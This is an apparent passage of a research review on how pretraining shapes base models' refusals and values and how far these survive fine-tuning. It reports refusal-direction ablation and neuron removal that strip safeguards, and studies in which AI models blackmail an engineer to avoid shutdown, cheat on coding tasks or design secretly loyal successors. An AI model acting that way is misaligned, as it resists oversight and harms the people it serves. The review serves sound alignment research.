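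Similar refusals could still come from different mechanisms in the base and chat models. To find out, Kissane and colleagues used a technique that Arditi and colleagues had developed on chat models. At each layer, a language model represents its input as vectors called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for 32 harmful instructions, did the same for 32 harmless ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. The difference is the "refusal direction". To remove it from the model, they changed every activation c to

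c′ = c − (c · r̂) r̂

where r̂ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1. The term c · r̂ measures how far the activation points along that direction, and the subtraction sets this component to zero. To cause refusals, they instead added a multiple of the direction to the activations at one layer.

Adding the refusal direction made the base models refuse over 88% of harmful requests, but they also began to refuse harmless ones. This worked whether the direction came from the base model or its chat version. In Qwen and Gemma, removing the direction almost eliminated the base model's refusals. The team concluded that post-training had strengthened a mechanism these two models already had.

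*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) qualifies that conclusion. It tested transfer both ways between base and post-trained models in four families, including the same Qwen and Gemma models. A refusal direction from the post-trained model worked in the base model, as before, but one from the base model had little effect in the post-trained model. The two refusal directions also differed. By contrast, the direction that separates true statements from false ones was nearly the same before and after post-training, and it transferred well. Post-training therefore seems to keep the base model's way of refusing and add something to it. Someone who starts from an instruct release inherits both parts, while someone who starts from base weights inherits only the older, weaker one.

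Yu and colleagues looked for individual neurons instead of a direction. With the weights frozen, they searched each base model for a small set of neurons that would produce refusals on its own while the rest of the network complied. The sets contained less than 1% of the candidate neurons. On new harmful questions, the small set refused every time and the rest of the network never did. On HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, switching off the small set of neurons raised the share of harmful answers from 48% to 91% for Llama, from 33% to 89% for Qwen and from 42% to 88% for Mistral. Switching off the same number of random neurons had a much smaller effect.

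The search rewarded exactly this division of labour, which makes the perfect scores less impressive. Repeated searches of one checkpoint found sets that overlapped by only 26% on average. A base model can apparently refuse through many partly separate routes, so a fine-tuner can't expect to remove refusal permanently by cutting out one compact part.

### Where the refusals come from

ChatGPT is the likely source of base models' refusals. After its release in November 2022, people posted its answers, including refusals, all over the web, and later models trained on those pages. Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 both came out after ChatGPT, and many of their base versions' refusals read like a chatbot's.

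In the comments on the post, Lawrence Chan pointed to how developers prepare their pretraining data. Alibaba's report on Qwen2 describes pretraining on text generated by earlier Qwen models and on "high-quality multi-task instruction data", and Chan suspected that Qwen 1.5 was trained on similar material. Google filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data to reduce unsafe text. If a filter removes most passages in which someone gets help with a crime, refusal becomes the more likely continuation of a harmful request, even if nobody has added any refusals. Another commenter doubted that such models should be called base models.

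LLaMA 1 doesn't fit either explanation well. Meta collected its web data before ChatGPT came out, and its other sources, such as books and code, probably contained few chatbot refusals. Yet the base model refused about half of the harmful requests, close to the average for all three models. Qi and colleagues had also found refusals in the base version of Llama 2 7B, whose data end in September 2022. Chan stopped supporting the filtering explanation after considering LLaMA 1, but still thought that filtering and text from ChatGPT might explain why newer base models refuse so fluently.

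A simpler explanation is that people refuse things too. One commenter argued that a base model predicts how an assistant would respond to a harmful instruction, and assistants often refuse. Another added that the model would predict a less scrupulous response from a "henchman". People online also often write that they can't help with something because they don't know how. This would explain why LLaMA's refusals were short and blunt. When the team strengthened them with the base model's own refusal direction, the model often answered that it was unable to do the task or didn't understand. Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT's answers, gives long moral explanations instead.

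LLaMA also differs internally from Gemma and Qwen. Removing the refusal direction didn't stop the base model from refusing. It did stop Vicuna, but only when the direction came from Vicuna itself. Fine-tuning LLaMA on ChatGPT's answers to make Vicuna may therefore have added a second way to refuse, whereas fine-tuning mostly reinforced the existing one in Gemma and Qwen. But LLaMA 1 was the only model from before ChatGPT that the team examined this way, and its lower capability could explain part of the difference. It sometimes just repeated the instruction.

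These explanations are compatible. Ordinary writing probably gives a model a rough tendency to decline harmful requests, and chatbot text and instruction data then make the refusals more polished. LLaMA refused about as often as the average of the three models, so the newer kinds of data may have changed the style of refusals more than their frequency. However, three models of very different sizes are not enough evidence to settle this.

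Hartford had encountered the same behavior while making uncensored models. In the model card for Cognitive Computations' *WizardLM-7B-V1.0-Uncensored*, Hartford warns that "LLaMA itself has inherent ethical beliefs", so no model built on it is "truly uncensored". The practical point holds up, since deleting refusals from the fine-tuning data doesn't remove those learned in pretraining. Calling them "beliefs" is a stronger claim, because the same model might predict a refusal from an assistant and eager help from a henchman. Whether pretraining also leaves lasting value leanings is a separate question.

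### How assistant behaviour enters through mid-training

Mid-training on instructions and dialogues, as in Olmo 3, makes the distinction between pretraining and post-training even less clear. When the text is a request followed by a good answer, a model that learns to predict it well is also learning to respond like an assistant.

Wang and colleagues showed that such data can directly shape a base model. In Olmo 3's mid-training data, 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces, which are step-by-step solutions written by other models, begin with "Okay". When the team made the base model begin its answers with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay", its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 42% to 78%. A version that Ai2 had trained with RL scored 75%. Much of what the model seemed to learn from RL was already in the base checkpoint, and RL mainly made the useful opening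 more likely.

The team then repeated a shorter mid-training run, of 10 billion tokens, with the word "okay" replaced by "chicken" throughout. After ordinary mid-training, a model that had to begin with "Chicken" got 2.4% of the problems right, and in one case it made up a problem about chicken nuggets. After the edited run, it got 37.2% right. Beginning with "Okay" still worked, probably because that opening already helped before mid-training. The experiment shows that mid-training data can determine which behaviour a given opening triggers. The evidence for refusals is only correlational. After "I'm sorry", the model's activations came to resemble those for refusal texts in its training data.

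Some researchers deliberately put refusals into pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) used language models to turn web pages that a classifier had rated as seriously harmful into conversations. In each one, a user asks for something harmful, such as malware or help with fraud, and an assistant briefly explains why it won't help. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes a related method that adds reflections on safety to the pretraining text. Before any fine-tuning, an attack that tries to make base models complete harmful text succeeded 9.89% of the time against an ordinary base model, and 2.92% and 1.01% of the time against two versions trained with reflections.

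Anyone who builds on such a base checkpoint inherits its safety training along with its mistakes, so a novelist who chose base weights to avoid refusals may still get them. The same study gives examples of needless refusals by SafeLM, another model whose pretraining included safety training. SafeLM refused to write about a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style, which it called inappropriate, and refused to write an advertisement for diapers because the product was for children.

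### What three developers put in their base releases

Arcee AI remarks in its announcement of *Trinity Large*, its largest model, that most base releases "have some instruction data baked in". It took its *Trinity-Large-TrueBase* checkpoint at 10 trillion tokens, before any instruction data and before annealing, the stage in which developers gradually reduce the size of the training updates toward zero. The 17-trillion-token Base checkpoint went through two further phases, of 4 trillion and 3 trillion tokens, and the annealing. Arcee recommends TrueBase for research and for fine-tuning from a clean start, but warns that the model is not aligned for safety or conversation, may behave erratically, and handles only about 8,000 tokens of context.

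TrueBase was trained without instruction data, but language models wrote part of its training text. Arcee's partner DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for the run, mostly by rephrasing. The last two phases together used only 7 trillion tokens, so if all of the synthetic text went into the run, at least 1 trillion tokens of it must have gone into the first phase, which produced TrueBase. That phase could also have included pages that quote chatbots. TrueBase may therefore still refuse some requests, but Arcee AI lists no refusal rate for it. Even with refusal rates for both checkpoints, a comparison would not isolate the effect of the instruction data, because Base was also trained on 7 trillion more tokens and annealed.

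Alibaba's Qwen3.5 base models are harder to classify. Unsloth, a company that makes fine-tuning software, reproduces Alibaba's description in *Qwen3.5-9B-Base*, its copy of the release. The description calls the weights "pre-trained only" and meant for fine-tuning and research, not direct conversation, but it lists the training stage as "Pre-training & Post-training". Alibaba also trained the special tokens that mark the start and end of each turn in a chat. This helps people who fine-tune with LoRA, because they usually leave the embeddings (the vectors that represent each token as input) frozen. If the markers were untrained, these users would have to train the embeddings too, and Qwen3.5 has about 248,000 of them. A marker gets a useful embedding only if it occurs in the training text, and text with chat markers in it is most likely chat. The description doesn't mention what that text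 was.

A user who noticed the contradiction asked Qwen on the model's Hugging Face page whether the checkpoint had received instruction tuning, chat data, safety alignment, preference training, or mid-training on reasoning and tool use. The user planned to do a complete post-training of their own and wanted to know whether the checkpoint was suitable, since earlier assistant training could confound the results. Qwen had not replied by late July 2026. Users can check this for Olmo 3 themselves because Ai2 published the data.

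The best comparison comes from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Its research team trained a 36-billion-parameter base model in two versions, one with synthetic instruction data in pretraining and one without, and released both so that the data wouldn't confound other people's post-training research. The card for ByteDance Seed's *Seed-OSS-36B-Base-woSyn* (2025), the version without, gives scores for both:

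| Test | With instruction data | Without |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 81.7 | 61.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 90.8 | 90.3 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 80.6 | 74.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions) | 65.1 | 60.4 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 84.9 | 84.8 |
| GPQA-D (graduate-level science) | 31.7 | 35.2 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 5.8 | 7.4 |

The instruction data added 20 points on competition mathematics and almost nothing on school mathematics or the older exam questions. The version without it did slightly better on graduate-level science and short factual questions. A fine-tuner who chooses this cleaner starting point therefore loses less performance than one might expect, and could probably recover some of the mathematics in post-training.

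ByteDance Seed gave the plain name, Seed-OSS-36B-Base, to the base version trained *with* instruction data. Nous Research used that version for Hermes 4.3, so even a company that prefers base weights to avoid other developers' assistants started from a model already trained on instruction data. The model card gives a safety score only for the finished Instruct model. Running Kissane's 100 prompts on both base versions would take little compute and would show how many refusals the instruction data contribute.

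### The assistant as a character

The idea behind the henchman remark can be generalized. To predict text well, a model has to predict what very different people would say next: a lawyer, a troll, a villain in a novel, an AI in a film. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from Anthropic, that a model learns to simulate all these characters in pretraining, and that post-training picks out one of them, the Assistant, and refines it. They trace the idea to several writers from 2022 onward. On this view, a base model refuses when the text suggests that the next speaker would refuse. That fits the Pythia test, where two sentences about a polite assistant raised the refusal rate from 13% to 100%.

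An earlier experiment also suggests that base models need to learn little to become assistants. *Response Tuning* (An and Kim, 2024) fine-tuned base models on answers alone, with the questions removed, and the models could then follow instructions. People judged 84% of the answers from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model acceptable, and 90% from the 9-billion-parameter one. When the training data also included a small number of refusals that explained what was wrong with the request, the models refused unsafe requests about as often as models trained in the normal way. The fine-tuning never showed the models which answer belonged to which request, so they must have learned to match them in pretraining. However, Gemma 2's pretraining data may have included chatbot text, so the ability could come from that, from ordinary human dialogue or from both.

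In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three instruct models play 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost, while answering the same 240 questions, and averaged each role's activations. They then subtracted the average over all the roles from the average activation when the model answered as itself, which gave a direction they call the Assistant Axis. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants lie toward the Assistant end, and bards, ghosts and hermits toward the other. Pushing an instruct model's activations away from the Assistant end made it more likely to drop its identity. Qwen 3 32B normally gave its own name even when told to act as a debugger, but after the push it introduced itself as a software developer called Alex Carter.

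Most of this work used instruct models, but the team ran two tests on base models. In one, they fed the instruct version's role-play answers to the base version of Gemma 2 27B and repeated the analysis. The main dimensions along which the characters differed were nearly identical, so the base model evidently distinguishes these characters in much the same way. However, the test doesn't show which character the base model would play by itself, because it was only processing text the instruct model had written.

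In the other, more informative test, the team took the axis from the instruct versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it at several strengths to the activations of the base versions. The base models then completed sentences such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", 400 times at each strength. With a stronger push toward the Assistant, the speakers more often described themselves as friendly, kind and helpful, and as therapists, consultants or other helpful professionals. They less often mentioned a religious or spiritual purpose. Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant comes mainly from helpful human characters learned in pretraining, and that post-training later adds features such as being an AI. But both base models date from 2024, when chatbot text was already common on the web. Repeating the test on LLaMA 1 would show whether the axis exists without that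 text.

Marks and colleagues report evidence against a strong version of their theory, in which post-training only selects a character and gives the instruct model nothing that its base lacked. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user says a coin flip will decide which of two tasks it gets. Heads meant working out the odds of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails meant writing a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The text stopped during the user's turn, just before the result. Claude continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The pattern held over 50 versions of the test with different pairs of tasks. The base model that Claude Sonnet 4.5 came from usually gave the two results about equal odds.

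So one of the Assistant's preferences, acquired in post-training, affected the text even when someone else was speaking. Marks and colleagues consider several explanations, including that the Assistant's traits may carry over to every character the model simulates, or that the network may have acquired preferences separate from any character. They don't think the evidence is enough to choose between these. They also cite comparisons of base and post-trained models that found a small number of internal features that exist only after post-training, under 1% of the total in one study. Many of these features relate to refusal, which is consistent with Du's finding that the refusal direction changes in post-training while the truth direction stays almost the same.

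## Do values learned in pretraining survive later fine-tuning?

Some values do survive, at least through the amount of preference training that most fine-tuners can afford. Models from different developers start with different leanings, and these differences can persist after identical further training. Values that researchers deliberately plant in a base model have survived less consistently, lasting through some kinds of post-training but fading in others. In one experiment, fewer than 200 contrary examples overrode them.

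### Reward models that prefer freedom or love

The most direct evidence on model families comes from reward models, which score answers to guide the training of other models. To make one, a developer usually takes an existing language model, replaces the part that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number, and trains it on pairs of answers to score the preferred one higher. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigated whether the finished reward model keeps the leanings of the original language model.

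In exhaustive token search, a reward model scores every token in its vocabulary as the answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This ranks all possible one-token answers without sampling. In earlier work with this method, a reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", while one built on Meta's Llama gave them to "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

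A result from one pair of words could be a coincidence, so the team also used word lists that psychologists have validated. Agency words are about a person's own goals, such as "success", "ability" and "freedom". Communion words are about relationships, such as "love", "family" and "friendship". Psychologists have used this distinction to show, for example, that recommendation letters describe women in more communal and less agentic terms than men.

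The team then compared ten leading reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma. They used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst, to see how each model ranked the nouns on the lists. For the best thing, the Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. This suggests the models weren't simply giving high scores to familiar words, since those words would then have ranked high both times.

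The group averages differed by about 0.4 standard deviations (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). If scores are normally distributed, a random score from the higher group is higher than a random score from the lower group about 61% of the time. The two families therefore overlap a lot, and neither simply prefers one kind of value. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. Communion words therefore outnumbered agency words at the top in both families.

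Results for a second word list, on moral values, were less clear. When asked for the best thing, Llama models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma models did, and Gemma models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care reversed when the question was about the worst thing, as the differences for agency and communion had. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they may only reflect how likely each model is to give those words in answer to this type of question, rather than its values.

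Five developers made all ten models, so the sample is also effectively smaller than ten. Three of the four Gemma models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama models has more than 8 billion. On this evidence alone, size or a developer's habits could explain part of the difference.

### The same difference in the pretrained models

Christian and colleagues therefore tested the language models themselves. They measured the probability that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, which are close in size, each gave to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers to the same questions. The instruct versions differed in the same way as the reward models, and so did the pretrained versions. The difference between the pretrained versions is the study's most relevant finding for someone who starts from base weights, because it was present before post-training.

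It doesn't show what in pretraining caused the difference. Developers choose different web pages, filter them differently and may add instructions and dialogues before they save the base checkpoint. A leaning toward "Love" could come from any of these.

To compare larger models, the team treated the difference between two language models as if it were a reward. The KL-anchored formula for preference training makes this possible: if training turned model 1 into model 2, the reward for an answer must have been proportional to log(p₂/p₁), plus a constant for each prompt, where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to the answer. The trouble is that this ratio can be enormous for tokens that neither model would ever produce. The team therefore multiplied it by the average of the two probabilities:

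score = ½(p₁ + p₂) · (log p₂ − log p₁)

Suppose Gemma gives a word a probability of 0.1 and Llama gives it 0.6 (made-up numbers). The score is 0.35 × log 6, or about 0.63. A junk token with probabilities of one in a trillion and one in a billion has a larger log ratio, 6.9, but its score is practically zero.

As a check, the team fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty". The score correctly ranked those ten words as the most changed. They then compared the small Gemma and Llama instruct models across the roughly 85,500 tokens that both vocabularies contain. "Freedom" was the word that most distinguished Llama, while "Love" was at the opposite end of the ranking, next to a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion parameters) with Gemma 2 models (2 to 27 billion), and the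 gap generally grew with size, so model size is unlikely to explain the original result. However, all 21 comparisons used the same question and only instruct models, so they provide little evidence of how other values change with size.

### How much preference data it takes

The next experiment tested whether training could remove the difference. Christian and colleagues made their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B's instruct version, with the same data and settings for both. They used LoRA and a standard loss for each pair of answers:

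loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference in scores into a probability. The loss falls as the preferred answer's score rises above the other's. The Skywork data set had about 77,000 pairs, and the team also drew samples of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a larger collection.

In the Skywork runs, the gap between the two families was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four checkpoints (saved every 1,000 steps), and then stabilised without closing. As expected, the Gemma model came to score "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower, while the Llama model came to score "families" and "marriages" higher and "decision" lower.

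More data helped narrow the gap between Llama and Gemma, and the source of the data made little difference. Roughly 100,000 pairs or more seemed necessary to mitigate the gap, which a well-funded team such as Ai2 could collect but is more than many fine-tuners have. A reward model built on a third family, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, preferred communion even more strongly than Gemma's did. Its gap didn't narrow at all in the Skywork run, and it still differed from both of the others after training on about 100,000 pairs.

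A likely reason the gap persists is that the loss only compares two answers to the same prompt. Preference data consist mostly of ordinary requests, and the two answers rarely differ on whether freedom matters more than love. Without such comparisons, the reward model has to generalise from what it had already learned. A few thousand well-chosen pairs about agency and communion might close the gap much sooner than 100,000 general ones, though the team didn't try this.

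The way a developer trains the reward model may also matter. Another group had trained a Llama and a Gemma reward model with a method that keeps the original next-token predictor and penalises changes that would damage the model's ability to generate text. The two models still showed a large gap after training on more than 630,000 preferences. The penalty ties each reward model to its starting checkpoint, so inherited values might therefore last longer. But the data and other parts of the training method also differed from the team's own runs, so the comparison can't isolate the penalty's effect.

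A fine-tuner can draw only limited conclusions from these results. The main results are about one-word answers, and a preference for the word "Freedom" may not predict how a model would advise someone torn between a career and a sick parent, although the team points to earlier searches with longer answers that gave similar patterns. The study covers two model families in depth and a third only briefly. The most important limitation for choosing a starting checkpoint is that the team trained all its own reward models from instruct checkpoints and none directly from base weights. Those training runs show that leanings present after the developer's post-training can survive more preference training. The only evidence that these leanings existed earlier comes from the pretrained models' probabilities.

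The results show that a model can also inherit values from the reward model used to train it. A fine-tuner might choose a base checkpoint for its values, then train it with a downloaded reward model built on a base model from another family. The KL penalty would keep the new model close to the first family's values, while the reward would push it toward the second's.

### Tact, honesty and irrational choices

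A different kind of test gave a similar result for models that write answers. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studied how models weigh honesty against kindness. In the test, someone has baked a cake that deserves one star out of five and asks how it tasted. The model chooses one of eight replies, made from four descriptive words and their negations. People in this situation often say something like "not amazing", which softens the verdict without hiding it.

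The team analysed the choices with a formula that psychologists had developed for polite speech. The probability of a reply u, given the true rating s, is proportional to

exp(α · [ω_inf · U_inf(u, s) + ω_soc · U_soc(u) + ω_pre · U_pre(u)])

U_inf measures how well a listener could work out the true rating from the reply, and U_soc measures how pleasant the implied rating would be. U_pre measures how well the reply conveys the balance of honesty and kindness the speaker wants to project. The three ω weights show how much each goal counts, and α shows how consistently the speaker picks the best reply. The team estimated the weights from a model's choices over many such stories.

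They did this repeatedly while training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each model went through one round of SFT and one of preference training. There were eight runs, one for each combination of model, preference data set and preference-training method, with two options for each. The weight the models put on different values shifted most in the first quarter of preference training. After that, Qwen still put more weight on being informative and Llama more on how the speaker comes across. UltraFeedback, a synthetic data set that rewards truthfulness and following instructions, raised the weight on information in both models. Anthropic's data set of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness raised the weight on kindness. Neither data set made the two models converge.

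The exception was PPO, a reinforcement learning method, with which all four runs ended at a similar value, about 0.7, for the balance that the speaker wants to project (1 means purely informative). With direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses no separate reward model, Qwen reached almost 1 and Llama stayed lower. The PPO runs all used the same reward model, ArmoRM, which could explain the convergence. ArmoRM is one of the six Llama-based reward models that Christian and colleagues examined. The SFT round on shared data may also have brought the models closer before the measurements began, in which case the study understates the original difference.

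Murthy's models were again instruct releases. The closest experiment that started from base weights studied irrational choices instead of values. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, measured 32 cognitive biases, including the framing effect, in which someone prefers a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". They trained two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's. If instruction data caused the biases, models trained on the same instruction data should have shown similar biases.

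The models grouped by pretraining rather than by instruction data. Two fine-tuned versions of OLMo had more similar patterns of cognitive bias than an OLMo and a T5 that shared instruction data. Three repetitions with different random seeds produced some variation but didn't change the conclusion. The team used LoRA for its own runs, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the same grouping appeared among versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fully fine-tuned on two shared data sets. OLMo and T5 also have different architectures, so the experiment can't separate the influence of the pretraining text from that of the model's design. Cognitive biases also may not behave like values, since companies rarely use instruction data to correct the framing effect but often use it to shape a model's opinions.

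When the fine-tuning data address a value, whether that value survives depends heavily on the training method. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used SFT on survey questions that divide Democrats and Republicans to give copies of the base model Llama-3.1-8B different political leanings. They then trained the copies again on similar questions. A second round of SFT with a roughly even mix of answers brought every copy back to the middle. DPO with an even mix left their leanings nearly unchanged, and the most partisan copies needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach the middle. These leanings came from fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show how hard it is to remove one that built up over trillions of tokens of pretraining. It does suggest that Christian's and Murthy's studies, which both end in preference training, would have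 found less inheritance if they had used SFT on examples about the values they measured.

### Changing what a model reads about AI

The studies so far compare models that differ in many ways at once. A cleaner test is to pretrain otherwise identical models on different text and give them all the same post-training. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this with text about AI in *Alignment Pretraining*. They worried that a model trained on many stories about deceitful machines would learn to predict that an AI assistant will be deceitful.

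They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. The first was trained on ordinary web text. The second was trained on the same kind of text after they removed most documents about AI, which made up about 9% of the pretraining data. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles and science fiction, which showed AIs in high-stakes situations behaving badly for one model and well for the other. To test the models, the team wrote 4,174 questions with two possible actions each. In one question, the AI is designing its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or secretly to its own. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action. The synthetic documents described situations like those in the article questions but not like those in the textbook questions.

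| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones, and a larger effect than removing text about AI. The textbook column shows that the models didn't just memorise answers to particular scenarios.

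All four models then went through the same SFT, on 2.15 million conversations, and DPO, on 270,000 pairs. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on additional good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, while the ordinary model chose it 34% of the time. The post-training data included about 150,000 safety conversations, but most covered user requests for dangerous or toxic material, and few dealt with an AI that could seize power or deceive its developers. Post-training therefore changed the tested behaviour little.

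Surprisingly, after post-training, the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI was less misaligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned to represent bad behaviour clearly may be easier to train away from it. But adding these documents near the end of base training could leave a lasting increase in misalignment.

The team also tried adding the good documents late. One model trained on them only in an extra billion tokens at the end, half of them synthetic, and scored 15.2% after post-training. A model that trained on ten times as many throughout scored 13.2%. Adding the documents late is useful to a fine-tuner who starts from base weights, because it takes only a short extra stage before SFT. Average capability scores fell by 2 to 4 percentage points for the models trained on good documents. The models are also small, their post-training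 included no reinforcement learning, and each score comes from a choice between two written options. A model that picks the honest option might still deceive someone during a long task.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested this with a larger model and got a more discouraging result. Korbak and colleagues took a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini and trained copies on about 340 million tokens of either Tice's good documents or the bad ones. They then used SFT and RL on mathematics, code and similar problems to teach all the copies to reason, including one trained on neither set of documents. They left out safety training so that it wouldn't hide the documents' effect.

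On Tice's own questions, the models still came out in the expected order, though with smaller differences. In more realistic conversations, the good and bad documents mostly had similar effects, and models trained on either kind behaved at least as well as the untreated copy. On tasks where the model acted on its own, such as coding problems it could pass only by cheating, the three copies had about the same average score. One possible explanation is that reading about misalignment makes a model more aware of it as a problem, however the stories end, which would also fit Tice's odd result with the bad documents.

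### Why the experiments disagree

Two months later, Anthropic reported that similar training did last. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. They concluded that safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat, and that in unfamiliar situations where the model had to use tools, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in dramatic stories. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one such test when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude, as one would expect if safety training had mainly shaped the Claude character.

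They then trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of the character it wants) and on stories about admirable AIs. With a large, well-made set of these texts, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the texts weren't about blackmail. In a separate run, the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning and grew.

The two companies' results conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI's RL trained reasoning about mathematics and code, while Anthropic's rewarded harmlessness, and values survive more easily when later training pushes in the same direction than when it targets something else. The documents also differed. Tice's show an AI choosing one of two actions and give its reasons, while Anthropic's describe a whole character at length, including how it thinks and handles criticism. On blackmail, the one test that both companies used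 in some form, OpenAI's model also behaved better after the good documents than after the bad ones.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, an independent team (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) then looked for the conditions under which such values break down. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships. They trained base models on documents that described AI dispatchers as either following a fair-allocation charter or always choosing the cheapest crew. After general instruction training, they trained the models on 8,192 assignments in which both policies led to the same choice, so any later preference for one policy had to come from the documents.

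With GLM-4.5-Air, the model trained on text about the charter followed it in 90% of new cases where the two policies disagreed. The team then replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with ones that chose the cheapest crew over the charter's choice. The model now followed the charter in 13% of cases, despite the earlier training on 190 million tokens. In conversation, it could still describe the charter, and its answers still favored following rules over making a profit. Someone who checked the model's values only by asking about them would have missed the change.

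The reverse experiment had a weaker effect. For the model trained on text about profit, the same share of contrary examples reduced profit-seeking choices from 92% to 46%. Perhaps ordinary pretraining had already favored choosing the cheapest option, making that policy easier to restore than to remove with a few examples. In another test, on a Gemma model, RL without written reasoning left every version choosing profit slightly more than half the time, whatever text it had been trained on. Baines and colleagues mostly trained each version only once, and the trading world is very simple, so these differences need to be replicated before anyone relies heavily on them.

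The results so far suggest that a planted value lasts best when later training supports it or doesn't address it. Tice's post-training rarely involved the tested behaviour, and the good examples kept most of their effect. Baines's contrary examples concerned the exact decision that the documents were meant to shape. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) similarly found that whether compassion for animals survived SFT depended heavily on the subject of the SFT data. It also suggests that fine-tuning may suppress such values without erasing them, which would be consistent with a model still being able to recite a charter it no longer follows.

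Overlap can't be the whole explanation, though. OpenAI's training on mathematics and code had little to do with deception or sabotage, yet the effect of the documents still faded. Longer RL, a different starting model or the documents themselves could be responsible, but the published experiments change too many of these at once to isolate the cause.

Early documents can also determine what a model learns from later examples. Anthropic's 2026 work on Model Spec midtraining found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on beforehand. Adding the documents reduced harmful behaviour in tests of autonomous behaviour more than fine-tuning alone did, at every fine-tuning set size tested from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. Similarly, the ambiguous assignments in the trading experiment taught one model to follow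 the charter and the other to pursue profit. Developers who fine-tune a base model entirely on their own data can therefore still inherit its leanings if the data fit more than one motive.

### Do models drift back toward pretraining?

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) argued that language models are "elastic", meaning that when an aligned model is trained further, it tends to keep what it learned in pretraining and forget what it learned in alignment.

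The argument treats a language model as a compressor. Text to which the model assigns high probability takes few bits to store, so training on a data set teaches the model to compress it. The smaller an earlier data set is, the more new training changes the model's compression of it. Alignment data sets are far smaller than pretraining data sets, so the model loses more of its alignment than of its pretraining. In Tice's experiment, for instance, the models processed about 550 billion tokens in pretraining and 4 billion in SFT.

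*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) explains that the theory predicts both resistance, meaning that a pretrained model is hard to align in the first place, and rebound, meaning that a more deeply aligned model returns to its pretrained behaviour faster once other training disturbs it. The 2024 experiments found that training a model back toward its earlier behaviour was easier than training it forward, and that rebound was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data. But the theory depends on an assumption about how the data are distributed, and the team lacked the resources to test it through the whole of pretraining and alignment.

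According to the elasticity theory, a fine-tuned model can drift back only if someone trains it further, because its weights don't otherwise change. Rebound therefore matters mainly to people who fine-tune an instruct release. Christian's reward models moved away from their starting values during training and then stayed roughly where they were. This lack of rebound doesn't contradict the theory, since the team never trained them afterwards on unrelated data.

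However, the amount of data can't be the only factor. In Tice's experiment, half a billion synthetic tokens at the end of base training had almost as much effect as ten times that number spread throughout it, so later text seems to have more influence per token. And if influence simply grew with the amount of data, 164 examples would not have overturned training on 190 million tokens about a charter. Elasticity could still hold for broad habits that run through most of the pretraining corpus, such as those that distinguish Llama from Gemma, but fail for a value that a developer added in one short stage.

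The pretrained behaviour that a rebounding model returns to has also changed since 2024. Many base checkpoints have now learned from assistant-like dialogues and refuse a good share of harmful requests, whereas the theory treats pretraining as the source of unaligned behaviour. If the developer has also added documents about well-behaved AI to the pretraining data, a model that falls back on its pretraining could become safer in some situations than the fine-tuner intended.

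## How much do the fine-tuner's own data decide?

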